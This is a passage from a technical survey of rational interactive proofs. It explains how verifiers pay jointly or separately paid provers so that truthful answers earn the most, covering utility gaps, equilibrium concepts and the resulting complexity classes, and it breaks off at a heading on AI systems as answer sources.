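| Oracle gate: the provers say "no" | 1/(p+1) | 0.1 |
| Oracle gate: they say "yes" and the proof succeeds | 2/(p+1) | 0.2 |
| Oracle gate: they say "yes" and the proof fails | 0 | 0 |
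| Oracle gate: the formula is invalid, or P3 and P4 contradict P1 | −2/(p+1) | −0.2 |

In their talk slides, Chen and colleagues call combining these rewards the main challenge of the proof. A true "yes" pays more than a true "no", so the team is tempted to falsify a gate in the lowest level, which would turn a formula without a perfect table into one that has one. The team would then earn 0.2 instead of 0.1 when the verifier picks the oracle gate, but −0.1 instead of 0.1 when the verifier picks the falsified gate. The verifier is equally likely to pick either, so on average the team loses twice as much from the lie as it gains.

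Lying could be profitable if one gate in the lowest level helped to compute three queries. A single false value would lose the team 0.2 but might raise the payment for each query by 0.1. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues duplicate gates until each query has its own part of the circuit, which makes the circuit larger but still only exponential in size. The team must then falsify at least three gates to change three queries.

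The team might also try to hide a false gate by having P1 report values that fit together but differ from P2's table. The verifier would then fine the team 1 with probability at least 1/3, so the average payment for this gate would be at most −1/3 + (2/3)(0.1), or about −0.27. If the team leaves the error visible, it gets −0.1. The large fine makes it better to show an error than to hide it, and the small fine makes it better to have no errors.

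Hiding a lie is easier at an oracle gate, because P1 reports p + 1 values there and the verifier compares only one of them with P2's table. Suppose that the true formula has no perfect table but would have one if a single bit were different. P1 can report the formula with that bit changed, and for p = 9 the verifier misses the change nine times out of ten. The average payment is

−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.08,

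which is less than the 0.1 for an honest "no". If the verifier doubled all the payments except the fine of 1, the average for this lie would rise to −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.26, and the honest "no" would pay only 0.2. The payments therefore have to shrink as the queries get longer.

Finally, the team may compute the right formula but give a false answer about it. If it says "yes" when no perfect table exists, it earns at most 0.2/3, or about 0.07, instead of 0.1. If it says "no" when one exists, it earns 0.1 instead of 0.2. The team therefore does best by giving the correct value for every gate, including the output gate, which makes the answer bit correct. For p = 9, a wrong answer bit costs the team at least 0.02 divided by the number of gates.

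### Long easy queries and short hard ones

This protocol covers every problem in EXP^||poly-NEXP, which the interval search also gave as an upper bound on MRIP. Chen and colleagues complete the proof by showing that this class equals EXP^||NP. They use a padding argument. Because complexity classes measure running time against the length of the input, making a hard query longer can make it count as an easy one.

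Suppose a nondeterministic machine, one that may guess, takes 2^20 steps to answer a 20-bit query. If the exponential-time machine adds 2^20 ones to the end of the query, the answer still takes about 2^20 steps, but this is now proportional to the query's length. The padded query therefore belongs to NP, and the exponential-time machine has enough time to write the extra ones.

For the other direction, a short NEXP query has to replace an exponentially long NP query. The short query consists of x and a number i, and its answer is "yes" exactly when the answer to the i-th query that the machine makes on x is "yes". The NEXP machine reruns the original computation to recover the long query and then answers it. This works only because the queries are non-adaptive. If the i-th query depended on earlier answers, the NEXP machine would need those answers too, and it cannot directly confirm that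 an earlier answer was "no".

### What an exponentially small loss means for real provers

A protocol with an exponential gap protects the verifier only if the provers care about amounts far smaller than any coin.

A team can lie at such a tiny loss without doing the whole computation, even though it has to be ready for a question about any gate. Suppose the circuit in the gate-checking protocol follows a machine's run step by step, and the team pretends that the machine stopped at its first step with the answer "no". A handful of gates at that step have false values. All the later gates only copy the state of a machine that has stopped, so the team can give their values without running anything. The verifier can catch the team only if it picks one of the false gates.

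If ten of 2^40 gates are false, the team loses at most about 10^−11 of the budget. Even if the honest computation cost only one cent, the verifier would need a budget of more than a billion dollars to make it worthwhile. A computation twice as long would cost twice as much and halve the loss, so the verifier would need four times the budget. In the averaging protocol with a hundred queries, a wrong answer costs the team at least 1/600 of the budget, so a budget of about six dollars would be enough to justify a cent's worth of work.

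## How few provers, rounds and bits are enough: results of 2016 to 2018

The theorems about the three classes allow polynomially many provers and rounds, but two provers and three rounds are enough to give a team its full power, whether the utility gap is constant, polynomial or exponential. P1 first sends the answer bit, then the verifier questions both provers, and then they reply.

A second prover is useless in a protocol with only one or two rounds. In a two-round protocol, the verifier sends the last message and nobody replies, so it can leave that message out, which reduces the protocol to one round. In a one-round protocol, the provers send all their messages before the verifier asks anything. They agreed on those messages beforehand, so one prover could send them all.

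Musatov and Potapov (2023), in *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs*, showed that one paid prover sending a single message of about log n bits can settle exactly the majority questions, such as whether more than half of a formula's settings make it true. They leave open whether a longer message would help. With any fixed number of rounds, one paid prover can settle only questions in the counting hierarchy, whereas three rounds are enough for a team to prove everything it could prove with more.

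### All the queries at once

For constant and polynomial gaps, the verifier runs a machine M that sends *a* queries to a NEXP oracle, settles each query with the flat-fee protocol and pays the average. It does not have to take the queries one by one:

1. P1 sends the answer bit c and its answers to all the queries. It can work out the queries by running M itself, since none of them depends on an earlier answer.
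2. For every "yes", the verifier draws fresh questions for an MIP proof that needs only one question to each prover. It sends P1 all of its questions in one message, and does the same for P2.
3. Each prover replies to all its questions in one message, and the verifier calculates the payment as before.

The provers now see the questions for every proof before they answer any of them. In a similar arrangement, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had mistakenly treated parallel copies of a proof as independent.

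A small game shows the difficulty. The verifier gives each of two provers, P1 and P2, a random bit. Each prover must then name a prover and a bit, and they win if their answers match and the named prover received that bit. One of them always has to guess, so they win half the time. If they play two copies at once, they can still win both with probability 1/2, rather than the 1/4 they would get by playing the copies independently. They agree to name P1 in copy 1 and P2 in copy 2. P1 uses its bit from copy 1 as its guess about P2's bit in copy 2, and P2 uses its bit from copy 2 as its guess about P1's bit in copy 1. If these two bits are equal, the team wins both copies, and otherwise it loses both. According to *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (2021), Raz proved that the chance of winning every copy still falls exponentially as the number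 of copies grows, but the rate depends on the length of the provers' answers.

The trick does not help a team that earns money for each copy it wins. If a win pays 1, the team gets 2 half the time and nothing otherwise. It averages 1, as it would from two separate games, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the outcomes are linked.

The questions about one formula also cannot make a false proof about another more likely to succeed. They come from separate coin flips, so the provers could have made up such questions before the protocol started and each taken the appropriate half. If that helped them, it would also help them in a single proof, where a false claim succeeds with probability at most 1/3. A wrong answer to a query therefore still lowers the payment for that query by at least 1/6 and the average payment by at least 1/(6a), as when the verifier takes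 the queries in turn.

### Writing out the whole conversation

With an exponential gap, M may make exponentially many queries, and P1 cannot list its answers. Chen and colleagues instead found a way to turn any MRIP protocol, with however many provers, into one with two. Their 2016 conference paper needed five rounds:

1. P1 sends the answer bit.
2. The verifier sends P1 all the coin flips that the original verifier would have used.
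3. P1 works through the original protocol, taking every prover's part, and sends the whole conversation.
4. The verifier picks one of the original provers and one round at random, and sends P2 everything that prover had seen before that round.
5. P2 sends the message that this prover would send next.

If P2's message differs from the one in P1's conversation, the verifier pays the team −1. If the two messages match, it computes the original payment R and pays the team R divided by twice the number of provers times the number of rounds.

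Since P1 knows the coin flips, it could write whatever conversation pays best given those flips. P2 does not know them and answers only once, so its possible replies fix a complete plan for all the original provers. Suppose the original protocol had two provers and five rounds. If P1 departs from the plan in one message, it has a 1/10 chance of triggering the fine, while the payment for a matching message is at most 1/20. P1 therefore does best to follow the plan, and the team does best to choose the plan that paid most in the original protocol. A lie that cost the team 1/6 in the original protocol now costs it 1/120, so a polynomial gap stays polynomial.

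This takes two extra rounds because the verifier cannot question P2 until P1 has written the conversation. With a third prover, the verifier could question each prover just once, which may matter if a worker is available only briefly, but it would still need five rounds. In 2016 Chen and colleagues left open whether three rounds were enough. They later showed that three are enough, by letting the verifier guess what the chosen prover has seen.

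In the three-round version, P1 first sends the opening messages of all the original provers, including the answer bit. The verifier then sends the coin flips to P1 and, at the same time, sends P2 the name of an original prover, a later round number and a random string of bits in place of that prover's history. P1 sends the rest of the conversation, and P2 sends the reply that the prover would give if the random string were its history. If the string differs from the history in P1's conversation, the verifier pays nothing. If it matches, the verifier compares P2's reply with the one in P1's conversation. It fines the team an amount of 1 if the replies differ and otherwise pays a small fraction of R.

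P2 cannot tell a real history from a random string, so it must plan a reply to every possible history. The plan is as complete as before, but the verifier can rarely check it. Suppose there are two provers, five rounds and four-bit messages. The provers speak in rounds 1, 3 and 5, and the verifier checks either round 3 or round 5.

| Reply that the verifier checks | What the prover has seen | Chance that the guess matches |
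|---|---|---|
| Round 3 | 2 messages, 8 bits | 1 in 256 |
| Round 5 | 4 messages, 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 |

The guess matches about once in 510 attempts on average. When it does, the verifier pays R divided by 2 × 2^20, or about two million. The first 2 is the number of provers, and the exponent 20 is the number of rounds times the message length in bits. This reduces the average payment to about a billionth of what it was, so a loss of 1/6 becomes about 1.6 × 10^−10. With 100-bit messages, the average payment would be multiplied by about 10^−211.

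The verifier could pay more for a match. In the example, the average fine for one false reply in round 5 is about 4,000 times the most the team could gain by it. But no payment may exceed 1, so the average payment is at most the chance of a match, which halves with every bit of history. Even if the original protocol had a constant gap, the new one has an exponentially small gap. The theorem about MRIP as a whole still holds, because that class allows exponentially small gaps. A verifier with a real budget would do better to use the five-round version.

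### Verifiers that read only a few bits

So far the verifier has had polynomial time. In 2018 Chen and colleagues studied verifiers whose running time is proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. For a question of a million bits, log n is about 20, so such a verifier can read only a small number of bits of the question and the provers' messages, at positions it chooses.

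A verifier that reads only one bit of the question can still learn something about the whole question. Suppose the question is a list of 1,001 bits and the verifier wants to know whether most of them are 1. The prover sends the answer bit, and the verifier reads one random bit of the list and pays 1 if it equals the answer. If 501 of the bits are 1, a truthful prover earns 501/1,001 on average and a lying one 500/1,001. Lying therefore loses the prover about a thousandth of the budget, and this loss shrinks as the list gets longer.

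Azar (2014), in *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs*, extended this idea to whole circuits. One paid prover can settle exactly the problems in uniform TC0 when the verifier runs in logarithmic time and the conversation takes about log n bits and a constant number of rounds. Circuits of threshold gates can solve these problems, which include dividing whole numbers, with polynomially many gates in a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1.

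Chen and colleagues showed that if the whole conversation has only a constant number of bits, a team cannot get beyond uniform TC0 either. Such a team has very few plans to choose from. For example, if P1 sends an answer bit and then each of the two provers answers a one-bit question with one bit, there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 plans. The verifier's coin flips have only polynomially many possible sequences, so a circuit can add up each plan's payments over all of them and pick the plan with the largest total. Threshold gates are well suited to this adding and comparing. Chen and colleagues also state that such teams can handle every problem in uniform TC0, but the one-prover protocols they rely on for this send about log n bits, so their proof firmly establishes only the upper limit.

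### A second prover in place of a long message

With about log n bits, two provers can do much more than one. They can settle every problem in P^||NP, such as whether the largest number of jobs a factory can finish by Friday is odd. Azar had covered the same class with one prover and one round, but his prover sends polynomially many bits.

Suppose his protocol for satisfiability is given a formula of 500 clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The prover uses the long message to send a setting of all the variables that satisfies as many clauses as possible, and the number k of clauses it satisfies. The formula is satisfiable if k is 500. The verifier picks a random clause, reads its three variables and pays $1,000 if the setting satisfies it. It then picks another clause, treats k/500 as a forecast that the setting satisfies that clause, and pays for the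 forecast by Brier's formula. A setting that misses one more clause costs the prover $2 on average, so the payment for the forecast has to vary by less than $2. Otherwise the prover might choose a worse setting because its result is easier to forecast.

The prover has to send the whole setting before it knows which clauses the verifier will check, so it cannot adapt the setting to them. The incentive to report the correct number is still weak. A prover that sends a perfect setting but reports 499 instead of 500 loses less than a thousandth of a cent out of a budget of about $1,000.

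Chen and colleagues replace the long message with a second prover. The verifier gives its coin flips to P1, who sends only the bits of the message that the verifier would have read. The verifier then asks P2 for the bit at one random position in the full message. P2 does not know the coin flips, so its plan must contain a bit for every position, which commits the team to a complete message that neither prover sends. If the verifier would not have read that position, it pays nothing. Otherwise, it fines the team 1 if the two provers' bits differ and pays a fraction of the original payment if they agree.

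Suppose the message has 2^20 bits, about a million, and the verifier flips 40 coins and reads 60 bits. The new conversation takes little more than a hundred bits for the coin flips, the 60 bits from P1, a 20-bit position and a few single bits. But the position is among the 60 only about once in 17,500 attempts, and the verifier then divides the original payment by twice the length of the message. All the average payments therefore shrink by a factor of about 37 billion. This factor is polynomial in the length of the message, so in theory the gap is still polynomial. To make a lie cost the provers as much as before, however, the verifier would need a budget about 37 billion times as large.

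The method also needs a precaution that Chen and colleagues do not mention. If the verifier reads more bits in some conversations than in others, its random position is more likely to fall among the bits read in those conversations, and the team could earn more by steering towards them. The verifier can prevent this by adding spare positions until the number of bits is the same in every conversation.

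Letting the provers send more does not help a logarithmic-time verifier, which can decide only languages in P^||NP even with polynomially many bits and rounds. Once the conversation is cut to about log n bits, there are only polynomially many possible questions, so a complete plan is short enough for an NP machine to guess. An interval search like the one for MRIP then finds the best plan.

All these protocols have polynomial gaps. A constant gap is hard to achieve when the verifier cannot read the whole input, since a single unread bit may decide the answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also considered a verifier that has polynomial time but only about log n bits of memory and log n coin flips. With one prover, one message and utility gap a(n), this verifier can decide exactly the problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve with about a(n) non-adaptive queries to an NP oracle. The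 same result holds for jointly paid teams, with NEXP in place of NP. One prover is enough for NP because the evidence fits in a message, and sending it commits the prover.

### From payments to verdicts

Chen and colleagues turn payments into verdicts with a lottery in which a win counts as acceptance. The lottery needs few extra coin flips. If a lie costs the provers at least 1/100 of the budget, eight flips are enough. Eight flips have 256 possible outcomes, so for a payment of 0.7 of the budget the verifier accepts on 180 of them, a chance of 0.703. The rounding adds at most 1/256 of the budget to any average payment, which is less than half the loss from a lie.

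The result is an ordinary proof only if the best payment for every "yes" question of length n exceeds the best payment for every "no" question of that length by at least 1/γ(n), for some polynomial γ. A utility gap does not guarantee this, as the averaging protocol's payments for a list of three Oracle-3SAT formulas show.

| Formulas with a perfect table | Average payment to a truthful team | Is the number odd? | Is it at least two? |
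|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | No | No |
| 1 | 2/3 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 5/6 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

For both questions in the table, a wrong answer costs the team at least 1/18. If the question is whether at least two formulas have perfect tables, the payment is at least 5/6 in "yes" cases and at most 2/3 in "no" cases, so the verifier can repeat the protocol and accept if the team wins the lottery more than about three quarters of the time. If the question is whether the number is odd, the payments for "yes" and "no" alternate, so no threshold separates them.

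The number of repetitions grows with the square of γ. By Chen and colleagues' calculation, a question of 1,000 bits with γ = 100 needs at least 26 million repetitions to bring the chance of error below one in a thousand. An exponential γ would require exponentially many repetitions, more than the verifier can run in the time it has.

Every problem with a protocol whose payments meet the condition also has an MIP protocol, so it belongs to NEXP. If a jointly paid team decides a problem outside NEXP, the best payments for "yes" and "no" questions must therefore overlap or differ by less than any inverse-polynomial fraction of the budget.

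## 2017 to 2021: provers paid separately, each for itself

*Rational Proofs with Non-Cooperative Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) proposed a model in which the verifier pays each prover separately, and each prover maximises its own average payment, whatever the others earn. This model, called a non-cooperative rational interactive proof (ncRIP), lies between two others. If the verifier pays its provers as a team, it cannot usefully ask one whether another is lying, because a prover who exposes a teammate cuts its own pay as well. It can ask this of two provers set against each other, but it has to assume that the prover with the true claim will play its winning strategy. In game theory, "non-cooperative" means only that the players decide individually, so ncRIP provers may still have reasons to help one another.

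Chen and colleagues posted the first version of their work in August 2017, presented it at a conference in 2019 and revised it until August 2021. They had in mind a customer who hires one company to solve a problem and another to check the solution. The provers are isolated, as in the team model, but the verifier now calculates a separate payment for each. Each payment and the sum of the payments must lie between −1 and 1.

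### A solver and a checker

Their simplest protocol is for three-colouring a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In the version from a 2019 talk by Chen and colleagues, Bob sends a colouring or says "no", and Alice checks any colouring he sends. The talk does not specify Alice's payment if Bob says "no", so the table uses zero.

| What happens | Bob gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
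| Bob says "no" | $1 | $0 |
| Bob sends a colouring and Alice approves it | $2 | $1 |
| Alice names a line whose ends have the same colour | −$1 | $2 |
| Alice names a line whose ends have different colours | $2 | −$1 |

One can solve this game backward, starting with Alice, who moves last. If the colouring is valid, she earns $1 by approving it and loses $1 by naming any line, so she approves. If the colouring has a mistake, she earns $1 by approving it and $2 by naming the faulty line, so she names it.

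Four points with a line between every two of them form a network that needs four colours. Any three-colouring Bob sends has a mistake, and he can predict that Alice will report it and he will lose $1, so he says "no" and earns $1. If one of the six lines is removed, three colours are enough, because the two points it joined can share a colour. Bob then earns $2 by sending a valid colouring, $1 by saying "no" and −$1 by sending a faulty one, so he sends a valid one. The verifier gets the right answer for both networks, and a wrong answer would earn Bob at least $1 less than the right one.

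For a network with a million points, the verifier reads at most two of the million colours, those at the ends of the line Alice names.

The same payments would fail with a team. Together Bob and Alice earn $3 for a colouring that Alice approves and $1 for a "no", so a team would always send a colouring, valid or not. Changing the amounts would not help, because the verifier reads no colours when Alice approves and cannot tell a false "yes" from a true one. For a team to answer truthfully, it would have to earn more from "no" than from an approved colouring on networks with no valid colouring, and less on the others, but neither total changes from one network to another.

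### Plans that have to be ruled out

Working backwards is easy here because Alice sees everything Bob has done. In most protocols a prover does not see the other provers' messages, and under a weaker notion of stability, a plan that gives a wrong answer can count as stable. Chen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a version of the flat-fee protocol for NEXP problems. The verifier pays each of the two provers 1/2 after a "no" answer. After a "yes" answer, it pays each of them 1 if their proof succeeds and −1 if it fails.

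Suppose the true answer is "yes". As with provers paid as a team, there is a bad Nash equilibrium in which P1 says "no" because P2 intends to send gibberish if questioned, although P1 would answer well. Game theorists call P2's intention an empty threat, because once questioned, P2 would earn more by answering properly.

A stricter notion therefore requires every prover to plan a best reply for every situation, including those the plan never reaches. This rules out the first bad plan but leaves another, in which both provers intend to send gibberish. Neither prover can make the proof succeed if the other sends gibberish, so gibberish is as good a reply as any other. Ruling out this plan requires comparing it with the plan in which both answer well and both earn more.

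### Strong sequential equilibrium

A prover who has to choose a message knows which messages it has received and sent, but usually several histories of the whole game fit what it knows. Game theorists call this set of histories an information set. Chen and colleagues define their first condition as follows. A strategy profile s is a strong sequential equilibrium if, for every prover i and every information set I at which i has to act, i's strategy from there on is a best reply to the other provers' strategies, where

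- if play under s can reach I, prover i judges the likelihood of each history in I from s by Bayes' rule;
- if play under s never reaches I, the strategy has to be a best reply whatever prover i believes about which history in I has occurred.

The second clause is new. The standard notion, the sequential equilibrium of Kreps and Wilson, also covers situations that are never reached, but it lets a plan be justified by particular beliefs about them. These beliefs must be the limit of those that would arise if every player made every possible move with some tiny probability. Chen and colleagues find this requirement artificial and quote Kreps's remark that "rather a lot of bodies are buried in this definition".

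Some games have no equilibrium that meets the stronger condition. Suppose P1 can take $2 and end the game, or take $1 and send the verifier a secret bit, which P2 then has to guess for a prize of $1. P1 always takes the $2, so P2 never gets its turn. Guessing 0 is not P2's best plan if P1 sent 1, guessing 1 is not best if P1 sent 0, and tossing a coin is not best in either case, so the game has no strong sequential equilibrium. It does have a sequential equilibrium, in which P2 plans to guess 0 because it believes that P1 would have sent 0.

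Chen and colleagues accept this because they design the games and can choose ones where the condition holds. In their NEXP protocol, the verifier asks P1 for a polynomial along a line and P2 for its value at one point on that line. P1 does not know which point. If P2 answers from a good proof, P1 can send the polynomial that agrees with P2's answers all along the line, which is the best reply wherever the point lies. According to the 2019 talk, the provers are not free to believe whatever they like about the verifier's coin flips, whose odds everybody knows.

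The new condition is also easier to check than sequential equilibrium. A computer can test whether a plan is a strong sequential equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but given only the plan, it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of beliefs would make it a sequential equilibrium.

### Dominance within parts of the game

The second condition chooses among the remaining equilibria and applies to self-contained parts of the game, which Kreps and Wilson call subforms. A subform consists of an information set and everything that can follow it, provided that a prover who acts inside the subform always knows that play is there. An equilibrium s weakly dominates another, s′, on a subform if every prover who acts there earns at least as much under s as under s′.

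A dominant strong sequential equilibrium must meet a condition in every part of the game tree, starting with the smallest. In the smallest parts, those with a single move left, it must weakly dominate every strong sequential equilibrium. In each larger part, it must weakly dominate every strong sequential equilibrium that meets the condition in all the smaller parts. A protocol is an ncRIP protocol for a problem if, for every question, at least one dominant equilibrium exists and every dominant equilibrium gives the right answer.

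In the NEXP protocol, the proof that follows a "yes" from P1 is a self-contained part of the game. When the correct answer is "yes", the two provers get −1 each if they both send gibberish in that part and 1 each if they both answer well. The test therefore rules out gibberish before anyone considers P1's first move, and P1, expecting the proof to succeed, says "yes".

### Adaptive queries

Separately paid provers can help a machine M whose later oracle queries depend on earlier answers. Under joint payment, a team could gain from a lie about an early query if the lie led to easier or better-paid queries later. Suppose M makes *a* queries to a NEXP oracle. The protocol uses three provers and five rounds:

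1. P1 sends the answer bit c and its answers to all *a* queries.
2. The verifier runs M with P1's answers in place of the oracle's. If M's output differs from c, it fines P1 an amount of 1, pays the others nothing and stops.
3. Otherwise, it picks one of the queries at random and sends it to P2 and P3.
4. P2 and P3 settle this query in the NEXP protocol, and the verifier pays them as described there.
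5. The verifier pays P1 1 if its answer to the query agrees with theirs and nothing if it does not.

In the example that defeats a jointly paid team, M asks about formula A, then about B after a "yes" or C after a "no", and only B has a perfect table. If P1 falsely says "yes" about A, M asks about B next. Half the time, the verifier sends A to P2 and P3, who say "no", and P1 gets nothing, so P1 averages 1/2 instead of 1. P1 has no reason to prefer B to C, because the verifier pays it the same for a correct "yes" as for a correct "no". In general, the first wrong answer in P1's list concerns a query that M really makes, since all the answers before it are right. The verifier picks that query with probability 1/*a*, so the wrong answer lowers P1's average payment by at least 1/*a*.

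P2 and P3 do earn more for a "yes", so they might want to change which queries M asks. Suppose M makes three queries, and the first is about a formula that has a perfect table. If M gets the true answer, its other two queries are about formulas without perfect tables. If it gets a false "no", they are about formulas with perfect tables. Here are two plans in which all three provers agree with one another:

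| | First query | Other two queries | Average for P2 and for P3 | P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tell the truth | 1 | 1/2 each | 2/3 | 1 |
| P2 and P3 would spoil any proof about the first formula, and P1 goes along | 1/2 | 1 each | 5/6 | 1 |

The second plan is a strong sequential equilibrium, and no prover earns less under it than under the truthful plan. A rule that compared plans only over the whole game would therefore choose the lie. The bottom-up test rejects it because the part of the game that starts with the first query is self-contained. After P2 and P3 receive that query, they receive no other, and each earns 1 by proving the "yes" and 1/2 by denying it.

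Besides separate payment, the protocol needs P2 to be unable to commit to an answer in advance. If P2 could publicly commit to answering "no" about the first formula, P1 would do best to match that answer, and P2 would average 5/6 instead of 2/3. The verifier would then get the wrong answer, even though neither prover had paid the other.

### What a wrong answer costs

For a team, the utility gap measures the fall in total pay. When provers are paid separately, it is less obvious which of them must lose pay, and when. In the spoiled plan above, P1 loses nothing. P2 and P3 lose only in the part where they answer the first query, and they gain over the game as a whole.

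Chen and colleagues therefore compare plans part by part. Let s* be a dominant strong sequential equilibrium. A protocol has utility gap α(n) if, for every plan s′ that gives the wrong answer, s′ reaches some self-contained part H in which a prover j has departed from s*, and

u_j(s* inside H, s′ elsewhere) − u_j(s′) > 1/α(n).

Here u_j is the prover's average payment over the whole game, so a loss counts less if play seldom reaches H.

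For the protocol with *a* queries, Chen and colleagues say that a wrong answer to the chosen query costs P2 and P3 5/6 each. That is correct for a false "yes", which pays at most −1/3 on average instead of 1/2, but a false "no" costs only 1/2, because it pays 1/2 instead of 1. The theorems still hold because they ignore constant factors. With a hundred queries, P2 and P3 each lose at least 1/200 by answering one query wrongly, and P1 loses at least 1/100 if it is the only one to lie. The three payments can add up to 3, so a verifier with a total budget of 1 has to divide them by three. The smallest loss is then 1/600 of the budget, compared with about 10^−70 for a jointly paid team.

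The definition replaces every prover's behaviour inside H at once. If P2 and P3 both spoil a proof, each counts as losing 1/2, although neither could recover that amount by changing its behaviour alone. A large gap therefore means that a prover loses a lot by lying, but the prover has a reason to change only if it expects the others to change too.

### The classes

Chen and colleagues determined exactly what separately paid provers can settle.

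| Utility gap | Jointly paid team | Separately paid provers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | P^\|\|NEXP[O(1)] | P^NEXP[O(1)] |
| Polynomial | P^\|\|NEXP | P^NEXP |
| Exponential | EXP^\|\|NP | EXP^poly-NEXP |

EXP^poly-NEXP contains the problems that an exponential-time machine can solve with polynomially long queries to a NEXP oracle, whether or not the queries are adaptive. The two classes are equal in the first and last rows. A machine with a constant number of adaptive queries can list all those it might need and ask them in parallel. An exponential-time machine can list every query of the allowed length. If its queries have at most 30 bits, there are about two billion of them. It asks them all at once, stores the answers and looks up each one when it needs it.

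A polynomial-time machine that makes polynomially many adaptive queries does not have time for such a list. Even so, no one has proved Malizia's conjecture that P^NEXP is larger than P^||NEXP. *Class Description*, a web catalogue of complexity classes, records a related result from 1989 that a polynomial-time machine that can guess as well as query a NEXP oracle solves no problems outside P^NEXP.

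Since P^NEXP equals EXP^||NP, the last two entries in the right-hand column are also the same class. Separately paid provers therefore reach their full power with a polynomial gap, and a team with an exponential gap can solve every problem they can. Chen and colleagues conclude that cooperating provers, unlike separately paid ones, cannot handle adaptive queries. More exactly, a team can handle them only with incentives too small to matter to a real prover.

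In their talk, they state that for every polynomially bounded gap g(n), separate payment covers g(n) adaptive queries and joint payment covers g(n) parallel ones. Roughly, with separate payment, a loss of a tenth supports ten adaptive queries. A jointly paid team that had to list every query that could come up in those ten steps would need 1,023 parallel queries, and the loss from a lie would be about a hundred times smaller.

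Chen and colleagues show that separate provers can do whatever a team can by adapting the three-round protocol in which the verifier guesses what one of the original provers has seen. The prover who writes out the conversation earns nothing for agreeing with the other prover and loses 1 for contradicting it. The other prover receives the original team's payment. The gap is exponential because the guess is almost always wrong. They comment that such a gap does not lead to meaningful protocols.

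### Cutting the game down to size

The upper bound requires a polynomial-time machine with a NEXP oracle to find the answer that a dominant equilibrium gives. Even for a single plan, the verifier's coin flips can produce exponentially many conversations, so the pruning lemma replaces them with a few representative ones.

Suppose the gap is 10, so some prover loses more than 0.1 through a wrong answer. The lemma divides the range of payments from −1 to 1 into 80 intervals of width 0.025. For a given plan and prover, it groups the verifier's coin sequences by the interval containing that prover's payment. It keeps one sequence from each group and gives it the group's total probability. A verifier that flips a thousand coins then has at most 80 branches to follow. The prover's average payment changes by less than 0.025. The loss from a wrong answer is the difference between two averages, so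 it changes by less than 0.05 and stays above 0.05.

To find a good plan, the machine then asks the oracle, for each interval of total pay, whether some strong sequential equilibrium has a total in that interval. Searching by total is enough because a plan that is best for every prover at once also has the highest total. For each interval with such an equilibrium, the machine finds one exact total by binary search, which takes adaptive queries. It reads off the pruned tree from the top down, then checks each self-contained part from the bottom up for an equilibrium that pays noticeably more. A plan that passes every check gives the right answer.

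The proof of the lemma has a weak step. To show that pruning creates no new reasons to deviate, Chen and colleagues assume that different payments lie in different intervals, but payments that are close together can share one. The theorem for polynomial gaps does not depend on this step, because an exponential-time machine can follow every coin sequence without pruning. This places all ncRIP protocols in EXP^poly-NEXP, which equals P^NEXP. The upper bound for constant gaps does rely on the lemma.

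### Are they more powerful than opponents?

Chen and colleagues say that non-cooperative provers are more powerful than competing ones, because refereed games decide only the problems in EXP. This comparison depends on the unproved belief that EXP is smaller than P^NEXP.

What the verifier can decide also depends on the opponents' memory. Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that a verifier with forgetful opponents is not limited to EXP. If one side is forgetful, the verifier can decide NEXP or coNEXP, which both lie inside P^NEXP. If both sides are forgetful, it can decide at least EXP^NP, which contains EXP^||NP and therefore every problem the verifier can decide with separately paid provers.

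A forgetful prover is in effect a team of isolated provers, so the paper compares two single opponents with a group that contains an isolated pair, P2 and P3. These two always receive equal payments, and the verifier uses them as an MIP team. If each opponent were also a team of isolated provers, the opponents would be at least as powerful as the ncRIP group. Feigenbaum remarked in her 1998 survey that no class is tied to games with hidden moves as robustly as PSPACE is to games with open ones, and the different results for the same two opponents support her remark.

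| Provers | What the verifier can decide | What it has to assume about them |
|---|---|---|
| Team, polynomial gap | P^\|\|NEXP | They choose the best joint plan |
| Team, exponential gap | P^NEXP | The same, and they care about minute losses |
| Separately paid, polynomial gap | P^NEXP | Each replies as well as it can and expects the others to do so, and none can commit itself beforehand |
| Two opponents with full memory | EXP | The one who is right plays its winning strategy |
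| Two forgetful opponents | At least EXP^NP | The same |

The verifier in a refereed game needs to assume nothing about the prover who is wrong. With separate payments, it depends on every prover.

### What each prover has to believe about the others

Backward induction assumes common knowledge of rationality, meaning that each prover is rational, knows that the others are, knows that they know it, and so on. In the colouring game, Bob tells the truth about a network that needs four colours only because he expects Alice to catch a lie. If he thinks she will approve a false colouring with probability q, he expects 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 dollars from sending one. This is more than the $1 he gets for an honest "no" if q is above 2/3. If the verifier raised the fine from $1 to $8, Bob would lie only if q were above 0.9.

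In the NEXP protocol, a prover's doubt about its partner leads to the opposite error. A prover who knows that the answer is "yes" earns 1/2 by saying "no" and 2q − 1 on average by saying "yes", where q is the probability that its partner will answer well. It therefore earns more by telling the truth only if it is more than 75% sure of its partner. Under the team version, which has no fine for a failed proof, 50% would be enough.

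A prover also has difficulty expecting the others to be rational if it cannot work out how the game will end. In *Short Sight in Extensive Games*, Grossi and Turrini study players who do not see the final outcomes and so cannot solve a game by ordinary backward induction. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the provers unlimited computing power.

Unlimited computing power also makes checking free. Suppose instead that checking a colouring costs Alice five cents. Checking earns her $1 when the colouring is faulty and nothing when it is valid, so she checks only if she thinks that more than 5% of the colourings Bob sends are faulty. If Bob never sent a faulty one, she would approve them all without checking, and he could then profit by sending faulty ones. So when checking costs money, the verifier cannot count on the truth every time.

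The model also does not allow binding agreements. A jointly paid team may safely agree on a plan beforehand, but with separate payments such an agreement can earn the provers more than honest play. If the same company secretly owned both Bob and Alice, it would send a false colouring, approve it and collect $3. The verifier could not detect this from the conversation, so it has to know who the provers work for before it chooses how to pay them.

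## 2018 to 2026: competing or cooperating AI systems as sources of answers

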